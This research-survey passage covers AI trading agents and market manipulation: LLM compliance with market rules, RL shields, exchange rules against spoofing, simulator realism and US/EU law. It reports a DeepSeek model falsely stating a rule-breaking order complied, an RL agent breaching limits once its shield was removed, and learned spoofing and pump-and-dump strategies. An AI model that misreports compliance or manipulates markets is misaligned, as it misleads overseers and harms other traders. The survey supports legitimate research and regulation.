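Telling an agent the rules is not enough to make it follow them. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of several simulated stock markets, including limits on price moves, resale and short selling. The software blocked every order that broke a rule, which made up 8.0% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 11.8% of Kimi K3's. In an earlier run, a DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, but tried to sell at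 that price and stated that the order complied. The software kept the markets free of violations, but the models had not learned to avoid them. Some checks also depended on account details missing from the models' instructions, so not every blocked order was a failure to apply a known rule.

Adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct to an agent's instructions can help in some cases. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without the reminder and 2 of 30 with it, in the simulator of Nandi and colleagues. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which only made it trade less. None of these sessions triggered the rules for spoofing, so they don't show whether a reminder would prevent it.

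Work on RL traders has combined penalties during training with hard limits on what the agent can do. In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) trained an agent to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges. The agent could not sell more than 10% of a market's volume in any minute or offer shares too far below the market price. If it proposed an order that broke a limit, a "shield" replaced the order with the nearest allowed one, and the agent lost reward.

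With the shield, the agent broke no limits, while an agent with only the penalties broke them 1.7 times a day on average. Trading costs were 2.15 hundredths of a percent with the shield and 2.05 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the training had not made it safe to remove the shield. When Borjigin and He switched it off partway through a run, the agent soon tried to sell about 20% of a minute's volume.

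These limits don't cover spoofing. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) similarly enforces risk limits on an RL agent and doesn't model spoofing. A volume limit is easy to enforce because a program can check each order against it. A shield against spoofing would have to classify a sequence of individually permitted messages, so it would depend on a detector, as Byrd's methods do.

The shield would also need to act early enough. If the sequence became suspicious only when the agent tried to cancel its bids, the shield could block the cancellation and leave the bids open for other traders to fill. That would make spoofing riskier, but it could also prevent an agent that wasn't spoofing from withdrawing an order when it needed to because the price had moved.

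## Market rules that make spoofing less profitable

An exchange can discourage spoofing without detecting it. A spoofer needs other traders to see its deceptive orders, and it must be able to cancel them cheaply before anyone fills them. An exchange can change its rules to make both harder, though such changes usually also burden honest traders somewhat.

### Hiding part of the order book

Wang and colleagues tested a rule they call cloaking. The exchange hides the best $K$ price levels on each side of the book but publishes the rest, along with every completed trade. If the bids are at 101.01, 101.00 and 100.99 and $K = 1$, the highest visible bid is 101.00, so a spoofer that stays one tick behind the visible bids has to place its spoof orders at 100.99 instead of 101.00. Spoof orders further from the best price have less influence. On a real exchange they would also be riskier, because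 the spoofer can't see how many shares are ahead of them. The simulated spoofer doesn't face that risk because it reacts instantly.

Honest traders lose information too, because some orders never become visible and others appear late. In markets without a spoofer, reading the order book generally stayed popular when one or two levels were hidden, but hiding more could make many traders stop, especially where the security's underlying value changed quickly.

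The researchers then let a programmed spoofer choose whether to spoof, while 64 ordinary traders chose their own strategies. Cloaking made spoofing less common in most settings and eliminated it in some. Hiding one or two levels left ordinary traders better off in two of the three environments. In the third, which had large shocks to the underlying value, they lost more from having less information than they gained from the protection.

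A spoofer can also send small test orders to find the hidden prices. In all ten cases that Wang and colleagues report, some version of this strategy earned the spoofer more than it had earned without it, often after only three to five attempts at a time. They nevertheless conclude that the effort and risk generally outweigh the gains. Attempts are free in the model, so cloaking might work better combined with a message fee.

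Evidence from Korea seems to point the other way. Spoofing there became much rarer after the exchange changed its disclosure rule. According to Williams and Skrzypacz, Lee and colleagues found that spoofing was more profitable when the exchange did not disclose prices. Khil, Park and Shin, in *The More Transparent, the Better?*, examined four increases in transparency on that exchange and found that investors cancelled fewer orders afterwards. The Korean and simulated results are compatible if spoof orders far from the best price mislead traders most when traders can see their volume but not their price, since cloaking hides both.

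### Traders who ignore part of the book

Traders can protect themselves without a new rule. Wang and colleagues' spoofer keeps its spoof orders just behind the best bid, so the researchers let book-readers ignore one price level on each side. The table shows book-readers' average earnings without a spoofer, and how much spoofing adds to the spoofer's profit when everyone reads the whole book.

| Shocks / observation errors | Book-reader: whole book | Ignoring best level | Ignoring second level | Spoofer's extra profit: bait behind best bid | Bait behind second-best bid |
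|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small / large | 658 | 650 | 658 | 42 | 11 |
| Medium / medium | 655 | 645 | 655 | 61 | 17 |
| Large / small | 649 | 641 | 649 | 42 | 11 |

Ignoring the second level of the order book costs honest traders nothing here, and when traders who read the book did so, the spoofer barely moved the price. The spoofer's obvious response is to move its bait orders to another level. Even against traders who read the whole book, moving them removes about three quarters of the spoofer's extra profit, but the rest could still make spoofing worthwhile. The search for new equilibria may overstate how well ignoring a level protects traders, because they could choose which level to ignore while the programmed spoofer appears to have kept its bait in the same place.

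In a second variation, book-readers bid slightly more, or asked slightly less, than their formula recommended. They earned more with or without a spoofer, and the price rise caused by spoofing faded faster, but spoofing still hurt them. Traders who combined the two variations earned more and were also protected from the spoofer.

### A market maker that quotes close to the underlying value

Gu and colleagues used a programmed market maker that posted a series of one-unit buy and sell orders on either side of the security's estimated value. They varied the spread between its first buy and first sell orders, and the interval, or price gap, between successive orders. They then tested a range of selling prices for a spoofer whose fake bid they had programmed.

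The table gives sell prices in ticks above the estimated value. The last column compares a spoofer that updates its orders every 50 steps on average with one that updates them every 167.

| Spread | Interval | Market maker's first two sell orders | Spoofer's best sell price | Extra profit from faster updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 8, 18 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 16 | 50 | 8, 58 | 40 | 26.5% |
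| 16 | 100 | 8, 108 | 100 | 20.6% |
| 64 | 10 | 32, 42 | 40 | 32.7% |
| 64 | 50 | 32, 82 | 80 | 21.1% |
| 64 | 100 | 32, 132 | 110 | 16.4% |
| 256 | 10 | 128, 138 | 100 | 14.2% |
| 256 | 50 | 128, 178 | 110 | 18.7% |
| 256 | 100 | 128, 228 | 140 | 12.6% |

The spoofer's best price is never above the market maker's second sell order. This fits one of Gu and colleagues' explanations, that buyers take the market maker's cheaper offers first, so the spoofer has to lower its own price. They add that these cheaper offers also counteract the fake bid, as a spoofer's own low offer does.

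In the most liquid markets, the spoofer sold about 1.5 units more than in the others but earned less per unit. It still made money in all nine markets. The researchers don't report what the same sell orders would have earned without the spoof orders, so some of that profit could have come from ordinary trading.

The experiment doesn't show whether liquidity would stop a learner from discovering spoofing, because even the spoofer that used RL was required to post the spoof orders.

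Williams and Skrzypacz instead find that spoofing is most common at intermediate liquidity, using a mathematical model in which traders choose whether to spoof. In their least liquid markets, many traders know the asset's true value and would not normally switch from selling to buying, so a cancelled sell order followed by a purchase looks suspicious. Gu and colleagues' book-readers never treat this pattern as suspicious.

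An exchange could require or pay market makers to keep their bid and ask prices close together. They would then lose more to better-informed traders and would need compensation. Paying them through rebates on filled limit orders could partly undo the benefit, because such rebates also reward spoofing. The approach also depends on the market makers not being the spoofers.

### Minimum resting times

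A minimum resting time prevents traders from cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a fixed period. Markets Media reported that a European Parliament draft of the EU's MiFID II trading rules set this period at 500 milliseconds. Fabre and Challet explain that a spoofer weighs the expected loss if its spoof order fills against the expected gain on its genuine order. A resting time increases that expected loss because the spoofer can't cancel the spoof order until the period ends.

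Suppose a spoofer uses a 200-share bid to gain 0.06 on a small sale (all figures are invented). If the bid fills, the spoofer has to resell the shares one cent lower and loses 2.00. Spoofing is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of a fill is below 3%. If that chance is 1% in every 100 milliseconds, a spoofer that cancels after 100 milliseconds makes money on average, but one that cancels after 500 milliseconds faces a 4.9% chance of a fill and loses money.

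The rule would do little against slower spoofing. In the market-maker model of Cartea and colleagues, bait orders stay in the book for a whole step, and spoofing could be the best policy even when each step lasted five seconds.

Gu and colleagues' comparison of fast and slow spoofers also suggests that a minimum resting time for orders would have a limited effect. Updating orders less than a third as often reduced the spoofer's profit by about 26% in the most liquid market and 11% in the least liquid. More of the slower spoofer's bait orders filled, but it also updated its genuine orders less often, so a resting time alone might reduce profit by less.

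A minimum resting time would also prevent honest traders from withdrawing orders when prices move. In *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, a review for the UK government, Farmer and Skouras argue, without testing it on data, that this would favour traders who send market orders and could widen spreads significantly. If they are right, the rule could partly undermine itself, because a wider spread makes spoofing more attractive to a market maker.

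In the simulations in OFCE's *High frequency trading and regulatory policies*, both resting times and cancellation fees had benefits unrelated to spoofing. They reduced volatility and made flash crashes less common, although markets recovered more slowly from the crashes that did occur.

### Speed bumps and periodic auctions

A speed bump delays messages on their way to the exchange, often by less than a millisecond. It leaves bait orders exposed slightly longer after the spoofer decides to cancel them, but an equal delay for everyone doesn't change whose message arrives first. If a further 350-microsecond delay applied to everyone in Byrd's market, the agent's cancellation would still arrive about 21 microseconds before an order its fastest victim sent at the same moment.

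Some designs would delay market orders but not cancellations. This protects honest market makers from trading at outdated prices, but it also protects spoof orders. Delaying only cancellations would make spoof orders riskier, but it would hurt honest traders about as much as a minimum resting time would.

In a periodic auction, the exchange collects orders for a set time and then fills all the compatible ones together at a single price. A spoofer therefore cannot sell first and cancel its fake bids afterwards. If it leaves in a fake bid high enough to affect the price, that bid may trade in the same auction as its genuine sell order.

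Spoofing can still work in an auction if the exchange publishes orders while it collects them. A spoofer could post a large bid, wait for others to raise theirs, and cancel too late for them to react. To prevent this, an exchange could ban late cancellations, end the collection period at a random time, or keep orders hidden until the auction. Honest traders would have to wait for each auction and, if orders were hidden, would have less information about the likely price.

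The Government Office for Science's *Minimum resting times vs call markets and circuit breakers* (2012) assesses periodic auctions (call markets) as a way to limit flash crashes. Auctions wouldn't prevent a pump-and-dump, since a trader could push the price up over several auctions and sell in later ones.

### Charges on cancelled orders

A spoofer has to cancel its spoof orders in every cycle, so a cancellation fee larger than its gain from the cycle would make spoofing unprofitable. But honest traders also cancel often, and they would pay the fee too. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of Nasdaq limit orders, or 19 for every one they left in place. At that rate, a fee of 0.1 cents per cancellation would add 1.9 cents to the cost of each order they didn't cancel.

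Under a flat charge, a market maker that often replaces small quotes would also pay more than a spoofer that posts one huge order. A per-share charge would target large spoof orders more directly. Byrd's learning agent learned to spoof despite paying a small charge for every message, so a token charge isn't enough to prevent spoofing.

Several exchanges have instead charged traders that send too many orders for each trade they complete:

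- **Oslo:** Jorgensen, Skjeltorp and Odegaard (2014) studied a fee on ratios above 70 to 1. Traders reduced their ratios, while market depth, spreads and volatility changed little. The exchange did not count orders that lasted more than a second or improved the best price.
- **Italy:** Friederich and Payne (2014), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, found that quoted depth collapsed in the most heavily traded stocks and that trades moved prices more. Spreads did not change.
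- **India:** Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2023) found that market quality improved when the fee applied to all orders. It had little effect when the fee applied only to some.

These studies measured market quality, not spoofing. A ratio fee is poorly suited to catching spoofers. In Byrd's eight-message example, the spoofer completes two trades, so it sends only four messages per trade, including cancellations. Oslo's exemption for longer-lasting orders would also cover spoof orders that stay in the book for several seconds. The Italian result suggests that a fee could make spoofing easier, because a spoofer needs a smaller order to unbalance a thinner book.

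A charge for cancelling orders could still reduce spoofing indirectly by making honest cancellations rarer. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, spoofing works because other traders can't tell whether someone cancelled for an honest reason. When honest cancellations are rarer, a cancelled order looks more suspicious and has less effect on the price.

### How a learner might respond

Most of these simulations used spoofers programmed to place a particular sequence of orders. If a rule makes that sequence unprofitable, a programmed spoofer can at best stop, while a reinforcement-learning trader can look for another sequence.

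Suppose a trader earns 10 per cycle from spoof orders near the best price, 6 from spoof orders further away, 4 from buying to start a trend, and 3 from honest trading. A new rule then cuts the profit from spoofing near the best price to 2. A test with a spoofer programmed to stay near the best price would show an 80% fall in profit, but a learning trader would move its spoof orders further away and lose only 40%. If the rule made both kinds of spoofing unprofitable, the learner would start pushing the price with trades. Minimum resting times and cancellation charges would not stop a pump-and-dump like the one Mizuta's program found, because it used no waiting orders.

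A few experiments have repeated the search for a profitable strategy after changing the conditions. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues recalculated the best policy after raising the cost of manipulation, and Gu and colleagues searched for a new selling price in each market. Nandi and colleagues repeated their searches, including one that used a simple RL method, under each cap on waiting orders. The best gains fell by about 37–44% under the looser cap and 59–67% under the stricter one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes related work in which a spoofer became less effective as it adapted to evade detectors, but warns that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge.

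In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the manipulative actions or a family of manipulative strategies. A more demanding test would retrain an agent like Byrd's, which has only ordinary actions, from scratch under each rule. It would also need to measure other traders' losses, because Byrd's agent sometimes earned less while doing more harm.

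## How realistic the simulated markets are

Results from artificial markets carry over to real exchanges only if the simulated traders react to an agent's orders much as real traders would. Researchers usually check whether simulated prices look like real ones, which is easier, but a market can pass that check even if its traders ignore spoof orders.

### Four kinds of training market

An agent can learn to manipulate prices only if the market reacts to its orders, as in Mizuta's experiment. To learn spoofing, the agent needs a market that reacts even to orders that haven't traded.

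| Training market | Where prices come from | Reaction to the agent's trades | Reaction to its waiting orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Recorded orders | Brief | None |
| Price-impact equation | A formula | Whatever the formula specifies | Usually none |
| Programmed traders | The traders' own orders | Yes | Only if some traders read the book |
| Generative model | New orders from a neural network | Yes, but too strong | Likely, but apparently untested with spoof orders |

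*Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in a replay of historical market data, the agent can use up recorded orders and briefly worsen its own price, but the price then has to return to its historical path. A fake buy order can only lose money in such a market, because a recorded seller may fill it but no recorded buyer will react to it.

Tsaknaki and colleagues modeled the market with an impact equation that has a term for trades but none for waiting orders, so an agent could learn to pump the price but not to spoof.

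A statistical model can also react to waiting orders. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, built one from two years of data on four US stocks to test trading strategies. At each step, it draws the next event at random, using the frequencies observed in books with a similar volume imbalance and spread. A large bid at the best price would make the book buy-heavy, and purchases would probably become more frequent, so a learner trained in the simulator might well discover spoofing. The spoofing would also keep working for too long, because the simulator keeps no record of cancelled orders and would react to later bait orders just as it did to the first.

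### ABIDES and its traders

Byrd's spoofing agent learned in a market of programmed traders running on ABIDES, open-source software that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in *ABIDES* (2019). The exchange and each trader are separate programs that communicate only through messages modeled on Nasdaq's. A central scheduler delivers the messages in order, to the nanosecond, after adding a delay for the sender's computation and a network delay that depends on the sender and recipient. To measure the effect of a single order, researchers can rerun a day with one trader changed while all the others draw the same random numbers. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) added an interface for RL agents.

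All this makes the exchange more realistic, but not the traders, and even a few traders can change what an agent learns. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained RL traders with the same reward and available actions in ABIDES markets with and without price bubbles. They created the bubbles by adding five "herding" traders, which chase trends with market orders, to 559 other programmed traders. Agents trained without bubbles followed short-term trends and made later bubbles worse. Agents trained with bubbles bought below the stock's underlying value and sold above it, which made bubbles smaller and rarer.

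Some evidence also suggests that programmed traders are less sophisticated than real ones. Byrd (2025), in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, built a smaller successor to ABIDES called minABIDES. ABIDES generates an artificial underlying value that keeps returning to an average, whereas minABIDES feeds complete recorded Nasdaq orders into the market alongside the programmed traders. Trend-following, value and order-book-imbalance traders tend to make money in markets with that kind of artificial value, but all three lost money on average against the recorded orders, even though those orders couldn't change in response to their trades. Traders with such simple rules are probably easier to mislead than the firms that trade on Nasdaq.

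### Stylised facts

Stylised facts are statistical regularities that researchers have found in the prices of many assets over many periods. A simulator's designers typically run it for a while, calculate the same statistics from its prices and compare them with real data. The usual list includes:

- **Fat tails:** Very large returns (percentage price changes) are much more common than a normal distribution would predict, though less so over longer intervals.
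- **Little correlation between returns:** Except over very short intervals, one return is of little use for predicting the direction of the next.
- **Volatility clustering:** Large price changes tend to follow large ones, in either direction, and this pattern fades slowly.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, used these tests on an early market made up entirely of RL traders. It had four market makers and ten traders that sent only market orders, each with its own neural network and reward. The researchers ran three versions. In the first, the agents trained for ten hours and kept learning during the test. In the second, they stopped learning after the same ten hours of training. In the third, they never trained, so their networks still had random settings.

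The table shows excess kurtosis, a measure of fat tails that is 0 for a normal distribution. The real data are from Google, Apple and Amazon shares on one day in June 2012.

| Market | 1-second returns | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 92.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Zero-intelligence traders | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| RL, still learning | 10.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
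| RL, stopped learning | 142.7 | 117.9 | 98.1 | 54.0 |
| RL, never trained | 74.3 | 38.1 | 26.7 | 16.9 |

The agents that kept learning came closest to the real data at intervals of 30 seconds and longer, while the untrained agents came closest at one second. But every market in the table, including the one with untrained agents, has fat tails that shrink over longer intervals.

Yao and colleagues then added a program that sold heavily for five seconds, paused for 400 and repeated this 88 times. They tested it in three simulated markets, which reacted differently even though all three had fat tails. The price fell and stayed down when the agents had never trained, and it recovered completely when they had stopped learning. When the agents were still learning, the price recovered partway, as it usually does after a large sale in a real market.

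The market makers that kept learning also began to react to imbalances in the order book. When the book was lopsided, they placed their orders further from the mid-price and lowered both their bid and ask prices. A spoofer could exploit that reaction, but the market makers had learned it from imbalances caused by real selling, and the researchers didn't test fake orders. Their simulated market would be well suited to testing whether market makers that keep learning come to ignore fake orders.

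A replay of recorded market data shows most clearly that matching stylised facts isn't enough to make a simulated market realistic. Its prices have every statistical property of real prices because they are real, but it doesn't react to anyone's orders. Noble and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Their basic model matched the average volatility of Pfizer's shares and most of the distribution of five-minute returns, but when a simulated trader bought heavily and then stopped, the price stayed at its peak instead of partly falling back.

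They corrected this by keeping a running total of recent trades:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{k:\,t_k<t} \left(1 + \frac{t - t_k}{\tau}\right)^{-3/2} \varepsilon_k \sqrt{V_k}$$

Here $t_k$ is the time of trade $k$, $V_k$ is its size in typical orders, $\varepsilon_k$ is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and $\tau$ is 50 seconds. When $\phi_t$ is positive, the simulator multiplies the chance of a sale by about $e^{0.036\,\phi_t}$. A purchase the size of four typical orders makes a sale about 7% more likely immediately afterwards and 3% more likely 50 seconds later. Before this correction, one strategy earned more the more stock it could hold. With the correction, it reached a point where its own price impact used up the extra profit. But $\phi_t$ includes only trades, so the correction does not make the reaction to cancelled orders more realistic.

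### How generative models react to inserted orders

A generative model of the order book works much like a language model. It trains on real order messages, learns to predict the next one, and can then produce new messages indefinitely. Nobody has to program the traders, so the model might contain a realistic reaction to an agent's orders. (Some models use the word "counterfactual" for something else. In *DiffLOB* (2026), the user chooses a future market condition, such as a spike in volatility, and the model generates order books to match it.)

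*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compared how far prices moved on average after market orders, limit orders and cancellations at the best prices in real and generated data for Google stock. One model's average error was 2.45 ticks and another's was 126. All the models became less accurate the longer they ran. The comparison covered cancellations, which matter for spoofing, but it did not test how the models respond to orders from an outside trader. As in the Nasdaq data on imbalance, the same news may cause both an order and the price change after it, so a model can match the average price move and still get the effect of an inserted order wrong.

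Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, did insert orders. They tested five generative models on five Nasdaq stocks, each time sending 100 market orders of typical size, or about a tenth of all market orders during that period. They compared the results with the square-root law, which describes how large trades move real prices:

$$I(Q) = \sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.5,\quad Y \approx 0.5$$

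$I(Q)$ is the expected price change from trading $Q$ shares, $V$ is the day's volume and $\sigma$ is the day's volatility. $Y$ sets the overall size of the effect. The exponent $\beta$ determines how fast the price change grows with order size. When $\beta$ is 0.5, doubling the order increases the price change by 41%.

A purchase can raise the price by using up the cheapest sell orders, even if no one reacts to it. To separate this effect from the simulated market's reaction, the researchers ran every test twice. In the "blind" run, the inserted orders traded as usual but the neural network received no record of them. The price moved at least three times as far in the normal run for all 25 combinations of model and stock, and more than ten times as far for 16 of them. The models had therefore learned to react to trades, although no one had trained them to do so.

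The reaction was much too strong, though:

| Stock | Exponent | Size of effect ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| Real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 |
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 |

Electronic Arts was the only stock missing from the training data, and its results were the furthest from reality. The simulated price also failed to fall back convincingly once the orders stopped. In real markets, about half the price change from a large trade has usually disappeared after ten times the trading period. In four of the five models of AMD, the price was still moving in the direction of the trades. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame short memory, since most of the models work with 500 messages at a time and a single test on AMD took about 40,000. But models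 with a 4,000-message window failed in the same way.

An agent trained in one of these markets could easily misjudge how profitable pump-and-dumps are. A price that stays up after the buying stops makes it easier to sell at the top, while an exaggerated reaction makes the agent's own sales more expensive. It is hard to say which error would matter more. Some of the generated prices also drifted without any inserted orders, by as much as 879 ticks in one model of Google, so an agent could make money just by betting on the drift.

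For Google stock, models whose order flow looked more like real data tended to have more accurate exponents, but for Microsoft stock they tended to have less accurate ones.

Nigmatulin and colleagues inserted only market orders, and there appears to be no published test of how a generative model reacts to a large limit order that its sender then cancels. Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect a reaction in *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*. They examined a small generative model and found that its internal state tracks order-flow imbalance, a measure that rises when traders add bids and falls when they cancel them. They could recover 59% of the variation in recent imbalance from that state, compared with 12% from the current order book. When they altered the state directly to indicate buying pressure, the model assigned a higher probability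 to a purchase coming next. A spoofer's bids might have the same effect while they stayed in the book.

Even then, the size of the reaction would be doubtful, because a model trained mostly on genuine orders would treat bait as genuine too. An estimate by Fabre and Challet has the same problem. They applied their neural network for cryptocurrency exchanges to every limit order over a few days in December 2024 and calculated that 31% of the large ones could have spoofed the market, though that doesn't mean they were spoof orders. The estimate depends on fake orders moving prices as much as genuine ones of the same size and position.

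Researchers could use the blind-run method to test how the model responds to spoofing. They would insert a large bid and cancel it, then repeat the run without giving the neural network any record of the bid. The difference between the runs would show how strongly the model reacts to the fake bid, but checking whether that reaction is realistic would require an experiment or enforcement data from a real exchange.

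### What the manipulation studies leave out

Most of the manipulation studies also leave out features of real exchanges that affect whether manipulation is profitable. The table gives the likely direction of the bias from each omission.

| What is missing | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and fines | Manipulation looks more profitable for the firm |
| Victims that adapt | Spoofing looks more profitable and longer-lasting |
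| Rivals of similar speed | Cancelling bait in time looks too easy |
| Deep order books | Spoofing looks more profitable than it would be in heavily traded stocks |
| Competing exchanges | Bait looks more influential, but schemes across exchanges can't appear |
| Queue position | Could go either way |
| Trading fees | Pump-and-dumps look more profitable |
| Rebates for limit orders | Spoofing looks less profitable |
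| A wide choice of actions and inputs | Some kinds of manipulation can't appear |

Speed matters because the spoofer has to cancel its spoof orders before anyone fills them. Byrd gave the learning agent an enormous speed advantage. In the real data that Noble and colleagues analysed, the fastest traders needed about 29 microseconds to receive an update and get a new order to the exchange. About a quarter of events followed the previous one too quickly to be reactions to it. Many of these probably came from several traders responding to the same signal at once. A spoofer that decided to cancel because the market was turning would often be racing sellers that had noticed the same thing.

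The depth of the book matters because Gu and colleagues found spoofing much less profitable in liquid markets, and many simulated books are thin.

Almost all the studies simulate a single exchange, whereas US shares trade on many. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) counts 16 exchanges in at least four data centres, with delays between them averaging about 100 microseconds. Suppose five exchanges each display 1,000 shares at the best bid and 1,000 at the best ask. A fake bid for 3,000 shares raises the volume imbalance on its own exchange to 0.6. Across all five, it raises the imbalance to only 3,000/13,000, or 0.23, which is below the buy-heavy threshold of 1/3, so a trader who watches the whole market might not react. A real spoofer, however, could place bait on one exchange and trade on another, a tactic that an agent with access to a single exchange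 can't discover. A surveillance team that monitors only one of the two exchanges might miss the connection.

The effect of queue position is harder to judge. New orders join the back of the queue at their price, which is how the replay simulator in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) treats an agent's waiting orders. Bait that the spoofer cancels quickly stays near the back, so it is less likely to fill than an average order. The spoofer's genuine sell order also has to wait in a queue, so it fills more slowly than average. The market-maker model of Cartea and colleagues has no queue and gives every order on a given side of a given book the same chance of a fill, so it probably overstates both the risk and the benefit of posting bait.

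These omissions probably make the reported profits too high. They matter less for the finding that a learner can discover manipulation, because the simulator a trading firm uses to train a real agent may also have no regulator, no victims who adapt and only one exchange.

### Quote stuffing and markets that can fall behind

*Quote Stuffing* describes two ways a trader can profit by slowing down other computers. Rival traders may fall behind because they have to process so many messages, or the exchange itself may lag behind other exchanges, which opens a gap between their prices.

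An agent can learn quote stuffing, which means slowing rivals with a flood of orders and cancellations, only in a simulator where messages take time to process and later ones have to wait. Suppose a rival's computer needs 10 microseconds for each message (the figures are invented). An agent that sends 1,000 orders and cancellations keeps it busy for 10 milliseconds. If the price changes in that time, the rival's orders are out of date, and the agent can trade against them.

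Many simulators include delays that don't grow when traders send more messages. *Fast Agent-Based Simulation Framework with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a trader's total delay as the sum of the travel time in both directions, the time the exchange takes to process its queue and the trader's own decision time. If a designer sets that total in advance, extra messages can't lengthen it.

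ABIDES comes closer because its scheduler holds messages for a busy program until that program is free, whether it is a trader or the exchange. But in the 2019 version, traders request the state of the book from the exchange and don't receive a message for every order. A flood of orders would slow the exchange rather than the other traders, and the agent's next order would have to wait along with everyone else's. To profit, the agent would probably need a second exchange that was still running on time. In minABIDES, traders choose how often they receive the order book, so a flood wouldn't give them more messages to process either.

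These designs may help explain why no published study appears to have found an agent that learned quote stuffing.

An agent trained in a generative market could learn a strategy that looks like quote stuffing but exploits the simulator's short memory. In the model that Mohl and colleagues studied, the parts that track order flow lose half their information about a message after another 28 to 66 messages. An agent that sent 200 meaningless orders could erase most of the model's record of earlier buying and selling, and might learn to do this if it made the next price move easier to predict. The strategy might be worthless on a real exchange.

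## Whether spoofing without intent breaks the law

Suppose a trading firm rewards an agent only for profit, and the agent starts posting bids that it cancels as soon as it has sold. Nobody at the firm wanted this or knew about it. Under US commodities law, the firm has probably not committed spoofing, because the offence depends on intent. Under EU law, it may well have committed market manipulation, which depends mainly on whether the orders were likely to mislead.

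### The US ban

Congress banned spoofing on futures and swaps exchanges in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering with "the intent to cancel" before the order trades. The CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), requires some degree of intent "beyond recklessness", so traders who cancel accidentally, carelessly or recklessly are not spoofing. Neither are those who cancel as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

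Industry groups asked the CFTC to count trading as spoofing only if the trader meant to mislead others, but it refused because the statute mentions only the intent to cancel. It also declined to treat a partial fill as proof of innocence, so a trader who meant to cancel a whole bid may have broken the law even if someone filled part of it first. To work out what a trader meant, the CFTC looks at market conditions, the pattern of trading and how the orders filled.

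The same part of the statute bans disorderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange sets the settlement price, and recklessness is enough to violate that ban. The CFTC noted that even orders that never trade can disrupt the close by sending false signals. A firm that was reckless but did not intend to spoof could therefore be liable for bait orders its agent posted during the close, but not for the same orders posted earlier in the day.

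The spoofing ban doesn't cover shares, which most of the simulations model. For shares, authorities rely on general rules against fraud and manipulation, and appeals courts have held that some forms of recklessness can meet the state-of-mind requirement of the main securities-fraud rule.

### Intent and causation

In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, which builds on the benchmark experiment, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman argue that when an algorithm learns to manipulate a market, both intent and causation are hard to prove.

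When a person writes a spoofing program, the code is evidence of intent because it contains an instruction to cancel the large order once the small one fills. Byrd's agent has only a table of at most 768 numbers. The entry for posting a bid may be higher than the entry for doing nothing, but the table doesn't show why. The people who built the agent chose a reward, a set of actions and a training market, and an honest firm might have chosen the same ones. If they trained ten agents and deployed the most profitable, they could have picked a spoofer without anyone deciding to spoof.

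The agent's own behaviour might provide evidence of the missing intent. Investigators with a copy of the agent could put it in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it cancels a bid before it is filled. They can rarely get such good evidence about a human trader's plans. But the statute applies to persons, so a prosecutor would still have to connect the agent's tendency to cancel bids to what someone at the firm intended.

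To prove price manipulation, which is a separate offence from spoofing, US authorities generally have to show that the trader caused an artificial price. This is difficult because regulators can't observe the same trading day without the trader, and news and other traders also moved the price that day. Wang and colleagues could measure a spoofer's effect because they ran the same simulated market with and without the spoofer.

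The link between a human decision and the agent's orders is also uncertain. An engineer who makes a market maker more tolerant of inventory may make spoofing its best policy, but a wider spread, which the firm may not control, can have the same effect. Chance during training can also affect which policy the agent learns.

Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price*, examines legal claims that a firm failed to supervise its trading. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, so the regulator would need to prove poor supervision but not intent to spoof. The rule doesn't cover unregistered firms, and a firm that had monitored its agent carefully would have a good defence.

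### How EU law treats misleading orders

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). The article explicitly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies.

The drafters seem to have left out intent deliberately. The same article prohibits spreading false information or supplying false inputs to a benchmark only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false, but it sets no such condition for orders.

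Article 12 would also cover much of the other behaviour in the simulations. It covers overloading the order book, as in quote stuffing, and placing orders that mislead by starting or exacerbating a trend, which could describe the buying phase of a pump-and-dump. It also covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. The misleading posts of Byrd's language-model trader would probably fall under the provision on false information, so what the firm ought to have known would matter there.

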